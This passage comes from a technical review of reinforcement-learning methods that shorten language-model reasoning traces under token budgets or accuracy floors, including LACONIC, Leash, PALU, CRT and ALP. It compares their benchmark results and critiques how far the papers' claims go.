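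The first inequality is more useful in training because the final multiplier appears in the training log. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, C(π*) is at most 0.5. If the multiplier settles at 0.02, clipping has reduced performance by at most 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

Even this holds only for an idealised version of the method, in which every update finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The convergence proof also requires the average length to change smoothly with the multiplier. That fails for the model described earlier, which can write only 1,000-token or 5,000-token traces. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, the long traces score higher when the multiplier is below 0.3, and the short ones score higher when it is above. The average length therefore jumps between 5,000 and 1,000, and the multiplier keeps crossing 0.3 without settling. Finally,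 the theorem applies only to comparisons with policies that fit the budget, so it does not limit the accuracy lost by imposing the budget.

### LACONIC's results

Liu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on about 40,000 competition problems. They gave DeepScaleR a budget of 2,000 tokens and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model it was developed from, a budget of 1,500. They cut off responses at 4,000 tokens in training but allowed up to 32,000 in testing. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

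| Training | DeepScaleR accuracy | DeepScaleR tokens | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | – | – |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

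LACONIC halved the length of DeepScaleR's responses and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other model, it cut tokens by 71% and accuracy by 2.1 points. But the budget accounts for only part of the shortening. Plain GRPO under the same 4,000-token cap shortened DeepScaleR's responses by 33% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Before training, DeepScaleR averaged 8,140 tokens on AIME, so the cap probably cut off many attempts that would have ended correctly. This strongly favors shorter responses during training, even without a length penalty.

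The fairer comparison is therefore with GRPO. On DeepScaleR, LACONIC used 29% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 1.9 points higher. On the DeepSeek model, it used 40% fewer tokens and scored about the same. More than two thirds of the 1.9-point advantage comes from AIME, a set of 30 questions on which LACONIC led GRPO by 5.2 points. On the DeepSeek model, it trailed GRPO by 1.7 points on the same questions. The experiments support the conclusion that LACONIC saved tokens without lowering accuracy relative to GRPO, but not that it made the models more accurate.

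Tighter budgets did cost accuracy. These results are all for DeepScaleR.

| Budget | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average tokens | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 34.8% | 2,462 | 1,556 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 31.2% | 2,410 | 1,516 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 29.6% | 2,119 | 1,353 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 28.1% | 1,643 | 1,049 |

The decline is gentle on MATH, where accuracy fell by less than two points over the whole range, and steeper on AIME.

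The average test length exceeded the budget in every row, by 64% in the last one. The method keeps the average within the budget only for the training questions. AIME, which is harder than most of the training set, counted for a quarter of the test average, and the tests had no 4,000-token cap. A company that sets B from its expected computing bill could therefore pay considerably more than planned if its users ask harder questions.

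Liu and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-8B with a budget of 1,000. Responses were 46% shorter than with GRPO, and accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.2%, which they call a modest change. The drop on AIME was larger, from 37.5% to 30.4%.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is encouraging but limited. Across GPQA, MMLU (a general knowledge benchmark) and a law school admission test, DeepScaleR averaged 31.7% after LACONIC and 32.3% after GRPO, and LACONIC used 44% fewer tokens. However, the model scored only 27.2% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it had little ability to lose on that test.

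Shorter responses also made training cheaper. Each step took 19% less time than with GRPO and used 22% less memory.

### Leash and its fixed-weight control

Li, Ma and colleagues allowed responses of up to about 31,000 tokens in training, to avoid confusing a budget with a tight cap. They used 3,939 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solved on some but not all of four attempts. They trained the Qwen model with targets of 12,000 and 8,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a target of 4,000.

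For each target, they trained two copies, one with a self-adjusting multiplier and one with the multiplier fixed at its starting value. Both used the same clipped cost. The table shows averages over four mathematics competitions, with 32 responses to each question.

| Model and target | Multiplier | Average accuracy | Change from original model | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 | fixed at 0.1 | 31.5% | −1.6 | 6,635 |
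| 1.5B, 4,000 | self-adjusting | 33.9% | +0.8 | 5,873 |
| 4B, 12,000 | fixed at 0.2 | 73.5% | −2.1 | 15,953 |
| 4B, 12,000 | self-adjusting | 74.6% | −1.0 | 14,428 |
| 4B, 8,000 | fixed at 0.2 | 69.9% | −5.7 | 12,072 |
| 4B, 8,000 | self-adjusting | 70.1% | −5.5 | 12,042 |

In the first two pairs, the self-adjusting multiplier gave higher accuracy with about a tenth fewer tokens. In the third, the two versions were nearly identical. With or without the adjustment, accuracy fell sharply at the 8,000-token target because that target was far below the original model's average of 19,553 tokens.

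Li, Ma and colleagues write that the self-adjusting versions consistently did better, but their tables contain exceptions. At the 8,000-token target, the fixed multiplier scored higher on AIME 2025 (67.5% against 66.5%) and HMMT (46.3% against 46.0%). At 12,000 tokens, it scored higher on GPQA (68.2% against 66.7%). They also credit the self-adjusting 4B model with the fixed multiplier's results on general reasoning at the 12,000-token target, a gain of 1.3 points and a 16.9% reduction in length. The self-adjusting model gained 0.5 points and shortened responses by 19.8%.

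Several other claims are too broad:

- Leash did not clearly outperform LASER-DE, a relative of LASER-D. LASER-DE scored 34.6% on the 1.5B model, 0.7 points more than Leash, and used 25% more tokens.
- The reduction of about 60% applies to the 1.5B model. On the 4B model it ranged from 20% to 38%.
- The abstract mentions results on coding and instruction following, but the paper reports none.
- The paper recommends a single default setting for all models. In the experiments, the step size was ten times larger for the 8,000-token target than for the other two, and the starting multiplier was 0.1 for one model and 0.2 for the other.

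None of these slips changes the comparison between fixed and self-adjusting multipliers. However, Li, Ma and colleagues did not train either model on the same problems without a length penalty, so the gains over the original models cannot be clearly attributed to the penalty. The 1.5B model's gain of 0.8 points could come simply from more training on mathematics.

### Comparing with more than one fixed weight

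Each fixed weight gives a different combination of length and accuracy, so a single weight may not represent fixed penalties well. The values 0.1 and 0.2 were starting points for the multiplier, and Li, Ma and colleagues do not report trying others. On the 1.5B model, the fixed penalty produced longer and less accurate responses than the self-adjusting one. A larger weight would probably have shortened the responses but reduced accuracy further, and a smaller one would probably have lengthened them. A better weight therefore seems unlikely to have closed the whole gap, but one run per setting is not enough to establish this.

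The control is also more lenient than an ordinary fixed penalty, because it penalises only tokens over the target. The experiment tests whether adjusting the multiplier helps, but does not compare Leash with a fixed penalty on every token.

The earlier test in which Liu and colleagues fixed LACONIC's multiplier is the stronger control because they tried three values. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the self-adjusting version scored about 5.5 points higher than a multiplier fixed at 0.05 and used only slightly more tokens, 1,643 against 1,528. A multiplier fixed at 0.01 was also less accurate than the self-adjusting version, at 45.6%, and used far more tokens, 2,897. A value between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better, but it would have had to improve greatly on both to match the self-adjusting version.

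In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) independently tested Leash's update rule on a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. They combined rewards for format, correctness and brevity, and compared fixed weights on brevity with a weight adjusted by Leash's rule. In one task, the model had to find when an event happens in a short video. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped the true interval for at least half of the total time the two covered. All results are averages over three runs.

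| Weight on brevity relative to correctness | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 2 | 37.8% | 468 |
| Self-adjusting | 40.2% | 556 |

Accuracy varied by five points across the fixed weights, and length by more than a factor of two. Linear interpolation between the runs at 0.5 and 2 suggests that a fixed weight would reach about 38.8% accuracy at 556 tokens. The self-adjusting weight did roughly 1.4 points better at that length. This advantage is probably real, because repeated runs differed by around 0.3 points where Li, Guo and colleagues measured them. Anyone who cared more about accuracy than length would still choose the fixed weight of 0.5, which matched or beat the self-adjusting weight on all nine accuracy measures in the study.

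This was not an exact copy of Leash. The brevity reward began to fall at 1,596 tokens, while the multiplier was adjusted toward an average of 2,500. Li, Guo and colleagues chose that target so that the final length would match that of their own method, which sets the weights separately for each group of responses. At that length, their method was more accurate than the self-adjusting multiplier on all nine measures. They argue that a single multiplier, even a self-adjusting one, penalizes length equally on questions where responses can be shortened without losing accuracy and on questions where they can't.

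If a constraint and a weight can lead to the same best policy, the advantage of a self-adjusting multiplier must come from what happens during training. The most likely reason is that the multiplier can reach zero. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO's normalisation cancels the multiplier, so lowering it has no effect on that group until it reaches exactly zero and the pressure to shorten responses ends. A fixed multiplier never reaches zero, so until training ends it keeps discouraging correct answers that exceed the budget.

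Training with a fixed multiplier and then switching it off for the last part of the run could test this explanation. If the result matched that of the self-adjusting version, a schedule would be enough and tracking the budget would be unnecessary. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li, Ma and colleagues report such a run.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a related flaw in adding the reward and the penalty before normalising them. The penalty changes the standard deviation, so changing the multiplier also changes how much correctness counts. In the earlier group of four, the correct responses had 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and the wrong ones had 2,000 and 6,000. With LACONIC's reward, a budget of 2,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 0.59, so each point of reward for correctness adds 1.7 to the advantage instead of 2.

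The paper addresses this by normalising the reward and the cost separately before applying the multiplier. When every response in a group is correct, the advantage then comes only from the cost and is proportional to the multiplier, so lowering the multiplier weakens the penalty gradually. The paper reports that this made the multiplier steadier. LACONIC and Leash both combine the reward and the cost before normalising, so they would probably benefit from the same change.

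### Why Leash stopped at half its target

When Li, Ma and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with a target of 4,000 tokens, the average length of its training responses fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000 and stayed there. The multiplier peaked around step 150 and approached zero around step 450. They interpret this as a sign that the model had satisfied the constraint and the penalty was no longer needed. The model did satisfy the constraint, but its responses averaged only about half the target length.

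The delay in the multiplier explains part of this. By the update rule, the multiplier peaks just as the average crosses 4,000 tokens, so the penalty was strongest when the model first met the budget. It then faded slowly. At an average of 2,000 tokens and Leash's step size of 0.005, the multiplier falls by 0.0025 per step, so it needs 200 steps to fall by 0.5. During that time, any correct response over 4,000 tokens still lost reward.

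The clipped cost explains more than the delay does. When responses average 4,000 tokens, many are normally longer, and the penalty discourages each of those even though the average is on target. By the end of training, nearly every response was under 4,000 tokens. The constraint on the average had in effect become a limit on each response, so the average had to be well below the target. The version with a fixed multiplier supports this explanation, because it has no delay and still ended with nearly all its responses under the target. The delay may explain why the self-adjusting version settled at a lower length.

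Once the multiplier reaches zero, responses can grow again only if longer ones are more often correct. A group that is all correct or all wrong provides no training signal toward longer responses. The run lasted only about 500 steps, too short to tell whether the model would have started using more of its token budget.

The model averaged 2,000 tokens in training but 5,873 on the four competitions used as tests, 47% over the target. Someone who saw only the training log might have adjusted the budget for the wrong reason.

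This kind of overshoot is familiar to control engineers, who call adding up past errors integral control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that training with a multiplier updated this way can oscillate. As a remedy, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a proportional term, which depends on the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is increasing.

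For Leash, the proportional term would matter most. When responses average 2,000 tokens, they are 50% under the target. A proportional coefficient of 0.2 would then lower the penalty weight by 0.1 immediately, which takes the existing rule 40 steps. The derivative term would help less, because Stooke and colleagues designed it to resist increases in cost, not to slow decreases. Neither term would change the clipped cost, so responses would probably still settle somewhat below the target.

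## Minimising length while holding accuracy above a floor

LACONIC and Leash limit average length. The two methods below instead set an accuracy floor, which they enforce by switching abruptly between shortening responses and protecting accuracy, rather than by gradually changing a multiplier.

### PALU's separate budget for each question

Gao and colleagues call their method performance-aware length updating (PALU). It gives each training question its own token budget L and tries to solve

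minimise L subject to R(L) ≥ C

where R(L) is the share of responses to that question that are correct and finish within the budget. The floor C was 0.8 in their experiments. The Lagrangian for this problem is

L + λ(C − R(L)).

PALU uses only the two extreme values of the multiplier λ. When accuracy on a question meets the floor, λ is zero and only length counts, so the budget shrinks. When accuracy is below the floor, λ is effectively infinite and only accuracy counts, so the budget returns to its maximum of about 16,000 tokens.

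PALU sets the size of each cut to the gap between the longest correct response and a chosen quantile of the correct responses' lengths, which was the median in the main experiment. A question whose correct responses vary widely in length therefore gets a large cut. The rationale is that the model has shown it can solve the question in far fewer tokens than it sometimes uses.

The model writes eight responses to each question, so it must get at least seven right to meet an accuracy floor of 0.8. Here is one question over three rounds, with illustrative lengths.

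| Round | Budget | Correct within budget | Longest correct | Median correct | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 7 of 8 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 16,000 − 5,000 = 11,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 7 of 8 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 − 6,000 = 5,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 8 | – | – | 16,000 |

In round 2, the correct responses have 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens. If the model writes responses of the same lengths in round 3, two of the correct ones exceed the new budget and count as wrong, so accuracy falls to 0.625 and the budget resets. With the 90th percentile instead of the median, the second cut would have been only about 1,800 tokens, and six of the seven correct responses would have fit within the resulting budget of 9,200. Gao and colleagues found that larger cuts shortened responses faster but slightly lowered accuracy.

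In round 3, the two overlong correct responses get the same reward as the wrong one, so PALU fails the ranking test. GRPO's formula gives all three an advantage of −1.29 and the five correct responses within budget +0.77. But the pressure to shorten responses ends as soon as it pushes accuracy on the question below the floor. A question that the model never solves more than six times in eight keeps the maximum budget throughout, so PALU never directly shortens responses to it.

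### How much of PALU's gain is ordinary reinforcement learning?

Gao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 12,000 mathematics problems. Its average response length over five benchmarks fell from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, and its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. The paper describes this gain of 7.6 percentage points as a 15% improvement, which is a relative figure.

The accuracy floor alone does not explain such a large rise in accuracy. The model was also trained on mathematics with a reward for correct answers, which can produce a gain of this size by itself. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained the same starting model using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, and its results on the same benchmarks are close to PALU's.

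| Benchmark | Start, measured by Gao and colleagues | PALU | Start, measured by Luo and colleagues | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.1% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.7% | 81.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 43.5% | 49.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Minerva | 26.0% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Average | 48.6% | 56.2% | 48.9% | 57.0% |

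PALU and DeepScaleR also trained on similar numbers of responses. PALU used about 1.9 million over 20 passes through 12,000 questions, and DeepScaleR had used about 2 million by step 1,520, shortly before it finished. DeepScaleR trained on more distinct problems, about 40,000, and its responses could be up to 24,000 tokens long in the last stage. PALU scored higher than DeepScaleR only on AMC. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 49.8%, three points below DeepScaleR.

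Ordinary reinforcement learning may also account for much of the shortening. In the LACONIC tests, DeepScaleR's responses on those four benchmarks were about half as long as its starting model's. PALU's responses averaged about 3,630 tokens, roughly 30% fewer than DeepScaleR's, although DeepScaleR began training with a limit of only 8,000 tokens. The best control would be a run on PALU's 12,000 problems with every budget fixed at the maximum. Without that run, the evidence suggests that PALU saves tokens but not that the floor makes a model more accurate.

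A second experiment supports this reading. Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, logic and science questions. They compared PALU with two methods that used a target of 8,000 tokens, one by tightening a cap in stages and the other by penalising responses beyond the target. All three methods raised accuracy on test questions of the same kinds. PALU's advantage was shorter responses, especially in science. The smallest model already averaged about 6,500 tokens on science questions, so a target of 8,000 had little effect, while PALU's separate budgets kept shrinking.

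### CRT's floor from a frozen model

Constraint-Rectified Training (CRT), from Wu and colleagues, sets its floor by the accuracy of a frozen reference model instead of a fixed figure such as 0.8. Each update in the first stage works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same batch of questions.
2. If the current model's accuracy is no lower than the reference's, apart from a small tolerance, the update makes responses shorter.
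3. Otherwise, the update raises accuracy and ignores length.

Suppose the reference scores 85% and the tolerance is one point. Training then favours shorter responses after a batch with 86% accuracy and correct responses after a batch with 83%.

CRT scores length with a sigmoid function, much as DDCA does, but it compares each response with all the others to the same question, not only the correct ones. A response of average length scores 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.73. An extra 200 tokens on an arithmetic problem can therefore count as much as an extra 4,000 on an olympiad problem. However, the average and standard deviation shrink as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them does not weaken, and only the accuracy floor limits how short they get.

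The second stage swaps the objective and the constraint, training the model to improve accuracy within a budget set to the length it reached in the first stage. LACONIC addresses the same length-limited problem, but here the budget comes from the first stage.

The switching rule comes from *CRPO* (Xu et al., 2020). Its algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimization, uses a batch to estimate whether the policy meets its constraints. If it does, the next update improves the main objective; if not, the next update reduces the violation of one constraint. Xu et al. argue that this avoids the delay in a multiplier's response. They proved that the gap from the best permitted policy and any constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. In the comparable result for a multiplier method, the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). If both bounds are tight, halving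 the violation takes four times as many updates with switching and 16 times as many with a multiplier.

The experiments used two small control problems, balancing a pole and swinging a jointed arm. Over ten random seeds, the switching method followed the constraint limits closely, while the multiplier method tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely, even with its best step size.

The proof covers policies stored as a table or represented by a two-layer neural network, with an extra error for the network. It does not cover a language model trained with GRPO. The theorem also describes a policy drawn at random from the iterations that passed the constraint check, whereas people usually keep the last or best-scoring checkpoint. It guarantees only that the violation is at most the tolerance plus the error in estimating the constraint, and that error matters a great deal for an accuracy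 floor.

### Switching compared with a multiplier

Wu and colleagues compared CRT with a primal-dual version, which enforces the same reference floor with a self-adjusting multiplier. They also trained a model using only CRT's first stage, for as many steps as the full method. All results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The in-domain tests are GSM8K and MATH-500, and the out-of-domain tests are SAT mathematics, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

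| Training | In-domain accuracy | In-domain tokens | Other accuracy | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.81% | 3,428 | 50.84% | 9,895 |
| CRT, both stages | 85.35% | 2,499 | 52.43% | 8,786 |
| CRT, first stage only | 84.52% | 2,550 | 52.03% | 8,613 |
| Primal-dual | 82.28% | 2,461 | 50.10% | 8,607 |

The full method scored three points higher in domain than the primal-dual version and used about 40 more tokens. Wu and colleagues credit the second stage with restoring accuracy once further shortening no longer helped. This explains only part of the gap, because the first stage alone already beat the primal-dual version by 2.2 points in domain and by 1.9 points on the other tests, where the lengths were almost the same. The switch itself therefore seems to help.

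Most of the in-domain gap comes from the easier benchmark. On GSM8K, the primal-dual model used 975 tokens and scored 79.24%, while CRT used 1,172 and scored 84.64%. On MATH-500, their scores differed by less than a point. This pattern fits a multiplier that responded too slowly. An accuracy shortfall of five points adds only 0.05 times the step size to the multiplier at each update, so shortening can continue for a long time before accuracy gets enough weight. A larger step size might have fixed much of this. Xu and colleagues found their own multiplier method very sensitive to step size, so a single primal-dual run is a rather weak baseline.

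Shortening responses may have lowered CRT's accuracy by about half a point relative to comparable training without shortening. This is a rough estimate because the study has no run trained for correctness alone. The closest substitute is its copy trained with L1's method, whose responses ended up no shorter than the starting model's. That copy scored 86.02% in domain and 52.98% on the other tests, slightly above CRT on both.

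Some of what CRT removed was repetition. Wu and colleagues ran the GSM8K responses through file compression, which shrinks repetitive text more. The starting model's responses compressed to 35.6% of their original size and CRT's to 42.3%. Longer texts usually compress better, so part of the change could come from length alone. But ThinkPrune's responses were about as long as CRT's and compressed to 38.8%, which suggests that CRT's were less repetitive.

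### Where the floor failed

Wu and colleagues suggest keeping several checkpoints from one training run so that users can choose between detailed and brief explanations, which they describe as control with correctness guarantees. One of their examples is to find the total fabric needed for a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The checkpoint from step 10 used 579 tokens, including repeated doubts about what "half that much" meant. The step 50 checkpoint used 268 tokens, and the step 110 checkpoint used 134. All three gave the correct answer of three bolts.

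The results for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, do not support a guarantee.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CRT | Tokens before | Tokens after CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.20% | 90.20% | 310 | 222 |
| MATH-500 | 85.62% | 82.94% | 1,113 | 790 |
| SAT mathematics | 99.02% | 98.83% | 1,260 | 318 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.38% | 64.06% | 1,895 | 1,387 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.38% | 20.21% | 6,382 | 3,264 |
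| OlympiadBench | 24.00% | 21.69% | 3,876 | 2,188 |
| Average | 65.77% | 62.99% | 2,473 | 1,361 |

Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell on every benchmark, including the two in-domain ones. The model had fewer unnecessary tokens to remove, since it already answered GSM8K questions in 310 tokens, a sixth of what the DeepSeek model used. CRT still cut its average length by 45%, more than it cut the DeepSeek model's. A working accuracy floor should have stopped the shortening much earlier.

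O1-Pruner, which balances accuracy and length with a fixed coefficient, scored 62.66% with 1,394 tokens on the same model. This was a third of a point below CRT at nearly the same length, so on this model an accuracy floor was hardly better than a well-chosen coefficient.

The DeepSeek model also lost accuracy on AIME 2024, from 30.42% to 28.54%, but this drop could easily be noise. The scores are consistent with 16 responses to each of the 30 questions, which would make the difference nine correct responses out of 480. Random sampling alone could give that difference a standard error of nearly three points. Qwen3-4B's decline is much less likely to be noise because it appears on all six tests.

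A later version of CRT, listed for ICML 2026 as *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Budgets via Constraint-Rectified Training*, keeps the reference floor and the two stages, and describes the length found in the first stage as a learned token budget. The original abstract reported that CRT consistently maintained answer quality, while the new one concludes that CRT improves the trade-off between accuracy and efficiency over other length-aware methods. The new claim fits the Qwen3-4B results better.

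### Sampling error in the accuracy check

A floor can act only on the accuracy that training measures. If n independent responses have a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 85%, this gives the following figures.

| Responses in the check | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5 points |
| 256 | 2.2 points |
| 1,024 | 1.1 points |
| 4,096 | 0.6 points |

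A relative floor requires measuring the reference model's accuracy as well. With 256 responses from each model, the standard error of the difference can reach 3.2 points. The error is smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Even so, a loss of 2.8 points, the size of Qwen3-4B's average drop, could easily go unnoticed in a single batch.

Noise in the accuracy estimate can keep a model below the floor even when errors are equally likely in both directions, because shortening can reduce accuracy faster than training restores it. If one shortening update loses as much accuracy as three accuracy updates regain, accuracy is stable only when a quarter of the updates shorten responses. With a standard error of 3.2 points and no tolerance, this happens when the model is about 2.1 points below the floor, because a quarter of batches still pass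 there by chance. In this example, the model stays below the floor for as long as training continues, even though the check works as designed. Quadrupling the batch size would halve the shortfall.

Averaging the measured accuracy over the last 20 batches would reduce the noise without extra responses. With 256 responses per batch, the standard error for one model would fall to 0.5 points. The average would also take longer to reveal a sudden drop in accuracy, so the method would lose some of the speed that makes switching attractive.

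PALU's check is much noisier because it estimates each question's solve rate from eight responses. For a question with a true solve rate of 0.8, the standard error is 14 points. A question with a true solve rate of 0.7 should fail the check but passes 26% of the time, and one with a true solve rate of 0.9 should pass but fails 19% of the time. Resetting the budget to its maximum when a question fails limits the harm from a mistaken cut. The first cut often leaves a budget that nearly all responses still fit, as in the example above, so the model usually has to pass by luck twice in a row before the budget excludes correct answers. At a solve rate of 0.7, this happens about 7% of the time. The drawback is that resetting the budget wastes tokens on questions that fail by bad luck.

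### Averages and unfamiliar questions

Even with perfect measurement, a floor on average accuracy permits losses on hard questions, as in the earlier mix of an easy and a hard task. These losses can be large when hard questions are rare. If hard questions make up a fifth of the training set, a two-point gain on the easy questions offsets an eight-point loss on the hard ones.

An average can conceal this kind of change, as it does in the DeepSeek model's results after CRT. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on SAT mathematics and 4.5 on AMC. These gains outweighed a loss of 1.9 points on AIME, and the average of the four tests outside the training domain rose by 1.6 points.

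The training questions can also differ from the questions users ask. PALU's model gained accuracy on four benchmarks but lost 1.8 points on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. Gao and colleagues do not claim that their method's concise reasoning carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

Training questions become unrepresentative as the model practises them, even if the subject stays the same. PALU's model saw each problem 20 times. If it partly memorised some solutions, it could meet the floor of 0.8 with responses too short to solve a similar new problem. A relative floor has the same weakness, because the current model trains on the questions used to compare it with the frozen reference. Its accuracy can stay above the reference's on those questions while falling below it on new ones. Checking the floor on questions kept out of training would avoid this but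 require generating extra responses.

### Choosing the floor

PALU's floor is absolute and applies to each question, while CRT's is relative and applies to an average. These choices are independent, so a trainer could also apply a relative floor to each question by comparing the model with a reference on that question. The table shows how absolute and relative floors would treat different questions if both applied per question, ignoring tolerances and sampling error.

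| Reference's solve rate on the question | Absolute floor of 80% | Floor at the reference's solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Accuracy may fall to 80% | Accuracy must stay at 100% |
| 80% | Accuracy must stay at 80% | Accuracy must stay at 80% |
| 50% | No shortening until accuracy reaches 80% | Shortening allowed while accuracy stays at 50% |
| 0% | No shortening until accuracy reaches 80% | Shortening allowed without limit |

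The absolute floor lets the model reason at length on hard questions and tolerates mistakes on easy ones. This is sensible while the model is still learning to solve hard problems, because a correct long attempt may be rare and valuable. The relative floor suits a model that has finished learning, because it preserves accuracy on questions the model already answers reliably and saves tokens on questions it can't solve. However, it also removes the long attempts through which the model might have learned to solve them.

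How demanding a relative floor is also depends on the reference model. DeepScaleR's starting model averaged 48.9%, and training for correctness alone raised this to 57.0%. A shortened model that held 48.9% would satisfy a floor set by the starting model while scoring eight points below what ordinary training could have reached. Using the correctness-trained model as the reference would set a higher floor, but it requires a complete training run before the shortening begins. CRT's second stage may recover some of the missing accuracy, but its floor does not require this.

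A trainer can set an accuracy floor for each difficulty level or subject, as a compromise between a floor for every question and a floor for the overall average. With 4,096 responses to different questions, divided equally among four groups, the standard error of each group's accuracy is at most 1.6 points. This is far more precise than an estimate from eight responses to one question. Separate floors also prevent gains on arithmetic from offsetting losses on olympiad problems. Gains on some questions can still offset losses on others within a group, so the groups need to separate the kinds of question on which the trainer is unwilling to lose accuracy.

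## Varying the penalty with difficulty and training stage

Unlike PALU and CRT, most adaptive penalties have no explicit accuracy floor. They adjust the strength of the penalty, or the length at which it begins, according to a question's solve rate, the model's recent accuracy or the number of training steps. The aim is to penalize length more where the model wastes tokens than where it needs them. Peng and colleagues, whose DDCA also scales its length term by the solve rate, describe the problem with a uniform penalty as a mismatch between difficulty and penalty.

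### A weight that rises with the solve rate

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) charges more per token on easy questions. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, define the reward as

R = r − βL × max(p, 1/K)

where p is the solve rate on the question and K is the number of responses sampled. The minimum of 1/K keeps a small penalty on questions the model never solves. Their main experiment used β = 0.0000001. (The DRPO comparison described earlier, in which ALP gave a long correct response 0.49, implies a weight about a thousand times larger.)

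| | Solved 8 times in 8 | Solved once in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token | β | β/8 |
| Penalty for 4,000 tokens | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| Reward for a correct response of 4,000 tokens | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

GRPO then rescales these rewards. Suppose half the responses to the easy question have 2,000 tokens and half have 4,000. Their rewards differ only because of length, so the shorter responses get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones get −1. On the hard question, the one correct response gets about +2.65 regardless of its length, because the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is much larger than the penalty.

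A constant weight of β would give almost the same advantages on both questions, because the solve rate cancels when every response is correct and hardly matters when some are wrong. With such a small β, ALP works mainly as a tie-breaker. Length counts when all the sampled answers are correct, much as it would under a separate accuracy floor of 100% for each question. It also counts when all the answers are wrong, and training then favours the shortest wrong one. Xiang and colleagues describe hard prompts as unhindered, but this is not true of prompts the model never solves.

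In practice the weight does not cancel completely. On a second model, lowering β tenfold lengthened MATH-500 responses from 679 tokens to 1,063. GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant may matter when rewards differ by so little.

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with ALP for 100 steps and stopped test responses at 4,096 tokens.

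| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |

The savings are large, but the test limit favors ALP. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off most of its attempts. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the model solves about a third of these questions when allowed more tokens. Xiang and colleagues tested no limit above 4,096 tokens, so their results don't show whether ALP preserved the accuracy gained from longer traces.

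They also measured how unevenly each model uses its tokens. ALP used 5.35 times as many on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original model. But Arora and Zanette's released model reached a ratio of 4.57 with a fixed parameter, which suggests that much of this adaptation doesn't require the solve rate in the formula. Xiang and colleagues compared ALP with released models, but did not train a copy with a constant penalty or one with no length penalty. The second comparison matters because *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that a short training context may by itself teach a model to write less.

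### Different treatment for correct and wrong answers

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) ran a matched test of a solve-rate penalty in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. Responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, and the penalty rose from 0 at 14,000 tokens to 1 at the limit. Wrong responses received the full penalty, while the penalty for correct responses was multiplied by the solve rate.

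A 15,000-token response, for example, has a penalty of 0.5. If it is wrong, it scores −0.5. If it is correct, it scores 0.5 on a question solved in all 8 attempts and 0.94 on one solved in only 1 of 8.

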